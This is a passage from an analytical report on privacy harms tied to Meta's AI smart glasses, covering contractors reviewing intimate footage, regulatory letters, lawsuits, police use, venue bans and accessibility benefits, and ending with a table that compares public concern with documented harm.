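The case that most directly concerns wearers comes from an investigation that two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, published on 27 February 2026. Naipanoi Lepapa, Ahmed Abdigadir and Julia Lindblom interviewed people in Nairobi who worked for Sama, an outsourcing company that Meta paid to prepare data for AI training. TechCabal, in *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses* (2026), and other outlets soon reported on the investigation.

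The workers prepared raw recordings for training by drawing boxes around objects and labelling images, video and speech. Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users' intimate moments* notes that they handled audio as well as pictures. They saw people undressing, walking naked out of bathrooms and having sex. They also saw bank cards. "We see everything – from living rooms to naked bodies," one told the newspapers, as quoted by The Decoder. Another, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See* (2026), thought the people in the videos didn't know about the recording, because "if they knew they wouldn't be recording".

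Meta didn't deny that contractors review footage. According to *Meta faces UK, EU privacy scrutiny* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2026), it replied that they see only content that users choose to share. It also pointed out that its privacy notice mentions human review, and that it filters the material first, such as by blurring faces. The workers said the blurring often fails. The law firm Stephenson Harwood sets out both positions, but people outside the two companies can't easily check how often it fails.

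Both sides could be telling the truth about sharing. A wearer may agree during setup to share data for AI training, then months later put the glasses down on a bedside table while they are still recording. The agreement covers that recording, but the wearer never decided to share the scene, and their partner never agreed to anything. Perfect face blurring would help only partly, since the body, the room and the voices would remain.

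Accounts of how much choice owners had also differ. Fortune (2026) wrote in March that the footage came from users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training, while The Decoder reported that owners cannot turn off the AI processing. The two reports may refer to different things. Meta has to process a picture for the assistant to answer a question about it, but doesn't have to keep the picture afterwards or show it to a contractor.

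The British and Irish data protection authorities wrote to Meta within a week to ask about its safeguards. In Kenya, a digital rights group called The Oversight Labs asked the data protection regulator to investigate whether the people recorded had consented to the recordings being used in training, and whether the processing was lawful there. The complaint covers conversations as well as images, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan rights group wants Meta's smart glasses footage investigated*.

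Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026) reports that Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation. The OECD's *Meta's AI Smart Glasses Lead to Worker Harm and Privacy Violations* (2026), a database entry written by software, gives a figure of more than 1,100 workers, which is probably everyone on the contract rather than the number who complained. Ending the contract stopped one group of reviewers from seeing the footage, but others may now do the same work, since Meta's terms still allow human review. The Sama workers also lost their jobs, including those who had told the public about the footage.

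The investigation led to lawsuits. A class action in a US federal court challenges Meta's claims that it designed the glasses for privacy and that users control their data, according to Fortune (2026). The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs extended the case to bystanders on 31 August. More than 70 people have also sued over the exposure of intimate images to data workers, and some say they didn't know their glasses had captured those moments. These are allegations, but they fit what the workers described.

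In October, owners of Meta's glasses wrote in online forums that the glasses had begun to record conversations without their consent after a software update. Meta told Gizmodo that it had fixed the problem but did not explain the cause. The posts alone can't show how many pairs were affected or whether anyone listened to the recordings.

### Strangers' images in AI training

On 29 October 2026 Wyden and Markey sent Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a second letter, this time about how Meta handles the pictures. The senators concluded from Meta's disclosures that it may keep images processed by the visual AI features and use them for training, with help from human reviewers. They wrote that training AI on intimate images of people without their consent, which bystanders almost never give, is "itself an invasion of privacy".

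Keeping the pictures worried them too, since a stored image can leak or be misused for as long as it exists. They distinguished between human review that the person in the picture has knowingly asked for and exposing "unsuspecting individuals' intimate moments to strangers for AI training". Their questions, as Cole and Yildirim report them, included:

- what safeguards Meta has against people capturing, disclosing or processing intimate images without consent;
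- whether, before release, it tested the glasses for safety, examined their effect on human rights and assessed how they might help voyeurs;
- which images it uses to train AI;
- whether people can have their biometric and other data deleted.

The senators also accused Meta of identifying risks to bystanders before it launched its first glasses in 2021 and selling the glasses anyway. Meta had until 25 November to reply, according to Mangalam's *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (2026).

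The plaintiffs in the class action put the number of strangers involved in the "millions" (Dupré, 2026, *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims*). That is plausible on modest assumptions. If one in ten of the roughly seven million pairs sold in 2025 belongs to someone who, once a month, asks the assistant about a scene with a stranger in it, Meta would receive 700,000 × 12, or 8.4 million, such pictures a year. The number of people would be lower, because the same person might appear in many pictures and not every picture would be used for training. The one-in-ten and once-a-month figures are guesses.

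A setting called "Store visual data from AI experiences" lets owners stop Meta from keeping the pictures, though not the voice recordings, according to *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI* (Komando, 2026). Only the wearer can make this choice, not the people in the pictures.

A right to deletion would be hard to use even if Meta granted it to everyone. A bystander would first have to know that someone had photographed them, and roughly when. Meta would then have to find that person among millions of unnamed pictures, and the obvious way to do that is face recognition, which is what many of these people object to. Deleting a picture also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Not keeping the pictures would be much simpler. Google, at least, has promised not to train on the images from its glasses.

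The harm done by training AI models on the footage is itself less clear. Complaints so far are about recording people, storing the images and showing them to workers. A contractor watching someone undress does that person great harm regardless of what the model learns, whereas using someone's blurred outline to help a model recognise a bus stop does very little.

### Police, employers and insurers

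Yildirim reports that immigration agents have worn Meta's glasses during raids in the United States, and 404 Media found that a Border Patrol agent had recorded one. The video exposed the people in the raid and anyone watching. It isn't clear what the agents did with the recordings. Body cameras also record raids, but the agency usually owns them and has rules for the footage, whereas personal glasses may send footage to the agent's own phone.

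The Department of Homeland Security has proposed developing smart glasses that identify people biometrically. In Senator Jeff Merkley's *Senators Markey, Merkley, Colleagues Sound the Alarm on Homeland Security Proposal*, the senators say that the department has already used face recognition to identify protesters and deter lawful dissent, and they fear that glasses would extend this. The glasses would let a government with its own databases and the power to arrest link faces to names. Police have concerns about smart glasses too, and the New York Police Department's counterterrorism unit reportedly warned about them in a 2026 memo.

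Police could also obtain footage without wearing smart glasses themselves. Companies that store customers' pictures generally have to hand them over when a court orders it, so investigators could request any image that Meta keeps for training.

The evidence about employers and insurers concerns what they could do under terms such as Magic Leap's and the gaps in American health privacy law. It is not known whether either has used data from glasses or a headset against somebody. Such use would be hard to discover, because a person who doesn't get a job or pays a higher premium seldom learns which data led to the decision.

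### Advertising based on gaze or body data

The evidence on advertising also shows only that misuse is possible. Meta's best-selling glasses don't track the eyes at all. Some Quest apps state that they collect data for advertising, but that doesn't show that an advertiser has used someone's gaze or heart rate.

Meta does use conversations with its assistant to choose ads. The German survey participants ranked text well below eye tracking, but an advertiser can learn what people want more directly from a transcript of their requests than from a record of where they looked.

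### Venue bans and wary owners

Philadelphia's courts banned smart eyewear from their buildings in March 2026, including pairs with prescription lenses, and MSC Cruises doesn't allow it in the public areas of its ships. Covert recording is a particular concern in court because it could expose a witness or juror. Fortune noted in March that people had worn Meta's glasses to a court proceeding about child safety on Meta's platforms. These bans are harder to enforce than bars' earlier bans on Google Glass, because staff must now recognise smart glasses that look like ordinary Ray-Bans.

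The backlash has also affected owners who did nothing wrong. In July, *The Meta Glasses Backlash Is Changing How (Or If) People Use Them* (Bell, 2026) reported that online criticism was affecting whether and how people wear Meta's glasses. *Vågar inte längre använda Metas glasögon* (Stenlund, 2026) reported that several users avoid wearing theirs in public because they fear what others will think. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had already advised people to reconsider in *Think Twice Before Buying or Using Meta's Ray-Bans* (Klosowski, 2026).

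These reports describe individuals, and journalists looking for embarrassed owners will find some, so the reports aren't evidence of what share of owners have changed their habits. Even a widespread change may not help bystanders much, because considerate wearers are the most likely to leave their glasses at home, while someone who films women for an audience has a reason to continue.

### What can be said for the glasses

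Blind people have the strongest case for using smart glasses. A camera at eye level leaves both hands free for a cane or a guide dog, and the assistant can read out a letter or describe a room. Through Be My Eyes, a wearer can also ask a sighted volunteer to look through the camera and help. Senator Markey and his colleagues accept this kind of human review of footage, at least for the wearer who asked for it. Even in their letter opposing Meta's face-recognition plan, they acknowledged that the technology might help blind and visually impaired people, who could learn who has just walked into the room.

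O'Hagan and colleagues' respondents were more lenient towards strangers with accessibility needs. A ban with no exceptions, such as one that covers prescription lenses, therefore most affects the wearers whom bystanders seem to mind least.

But the defence justifies some practices much better than others. To describe a room, the glasses need a camera and a model that processes the picture for a few seconds. Meta doesn't have to store the picture or have a contractor label it, although more training data might well improve the descriptions. Face recognition for blind wearers could likewise be restricted to friends and relatives who have agreed to it, so that it couldn't identify strangers on a subway.

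Meta also defends the glasses by comparing them to phones, which Cole dismisses as playing dumb. The comparison is partly fair for AI training, because a person who photographs a street with a phone and sends the picture to a chatbot also gives strangers' faces to an AI company, though people are likely to do this more often with glasses. Unlike phones, the glasses also have a light to warn people nearby, so they are more open in that respect.

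The comparison with phones is weaker for covert filming, because people can see a raised phone and object or walk away. The massage-parlour videos depended on the workers talking to a man who seemed to be wearing ordinary glasses. These cases support the concerns of people in O'Hagan and colleagues' survey who worried more about a headset than a phone.

Known cases are also few compared with the millions of pairs sold, and most owners presumably film their children and holidays. But people can report only the filming they discover, so the true number must be higher, though nobody knows by how much.

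### Fears set against cases

Concern and documented harm match most closely for video and audio, which people ranked near the top and which feature in the worst cases. Location came first in the German ranking, but none of the harms described above began with the glasses' own location data. People fear that location data will let a stranger find them. Men did find and stalk the BBC's interviewee, but they did so after seeing a video of her.

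They also differ on text, which few people ranked highly although Meta uses transcripts for both training and advertising. The rankings are also limited because Bozkir and Kasneci asked people about their own data, while many of the people harmed were bystanders.

In the table, places are out of the twelve data types in Bozkir and Kasneci's survey unless the entry names another source.

| Mechanism | Data type | Place in the rankings | Evidence of harm | Concern and harm compared |
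|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert filming and posting | Video, audio | 2nd and 3rd | Strong: victims' accounts, police cases, cameras disabled by Meta | Agree |
| Linking a face to a name | Face images | Not on the list; 19 of Gallardo and colleagues' 21 interviewees uneasy | Moderate: a working demonstration and company plans, but few known victims | Concern runs ahead |
| Contractors viewing footage | Video, images, audio | 2nd, 4th and 3rd | Strong that it happened; Meta and the workers disagree about consent and blurring | Agree |
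| Training AI on footage and speech | Images, audio, text | 4th, 3rd and 8th | Strong that Meta's terms allow it; harm from training itself unclear | Agree on images and audio; text may deserve more concern |
| Police and immigration agents | Video, face images | 2nd; faces not on the list | Moderate that agents wore the glasses; weak on what followed | Unclear |
| Employers and insurers | Eye tracking, heart rate | 5th and 9th | Open question: the terms and legal gaps are known, their use is not | Can't be compared yet |
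| Advertising from gaze or body data | Eye tracking, heart rate | 5th and 9th | Open question: the documented practice uses conversations | Can't be compared yet |
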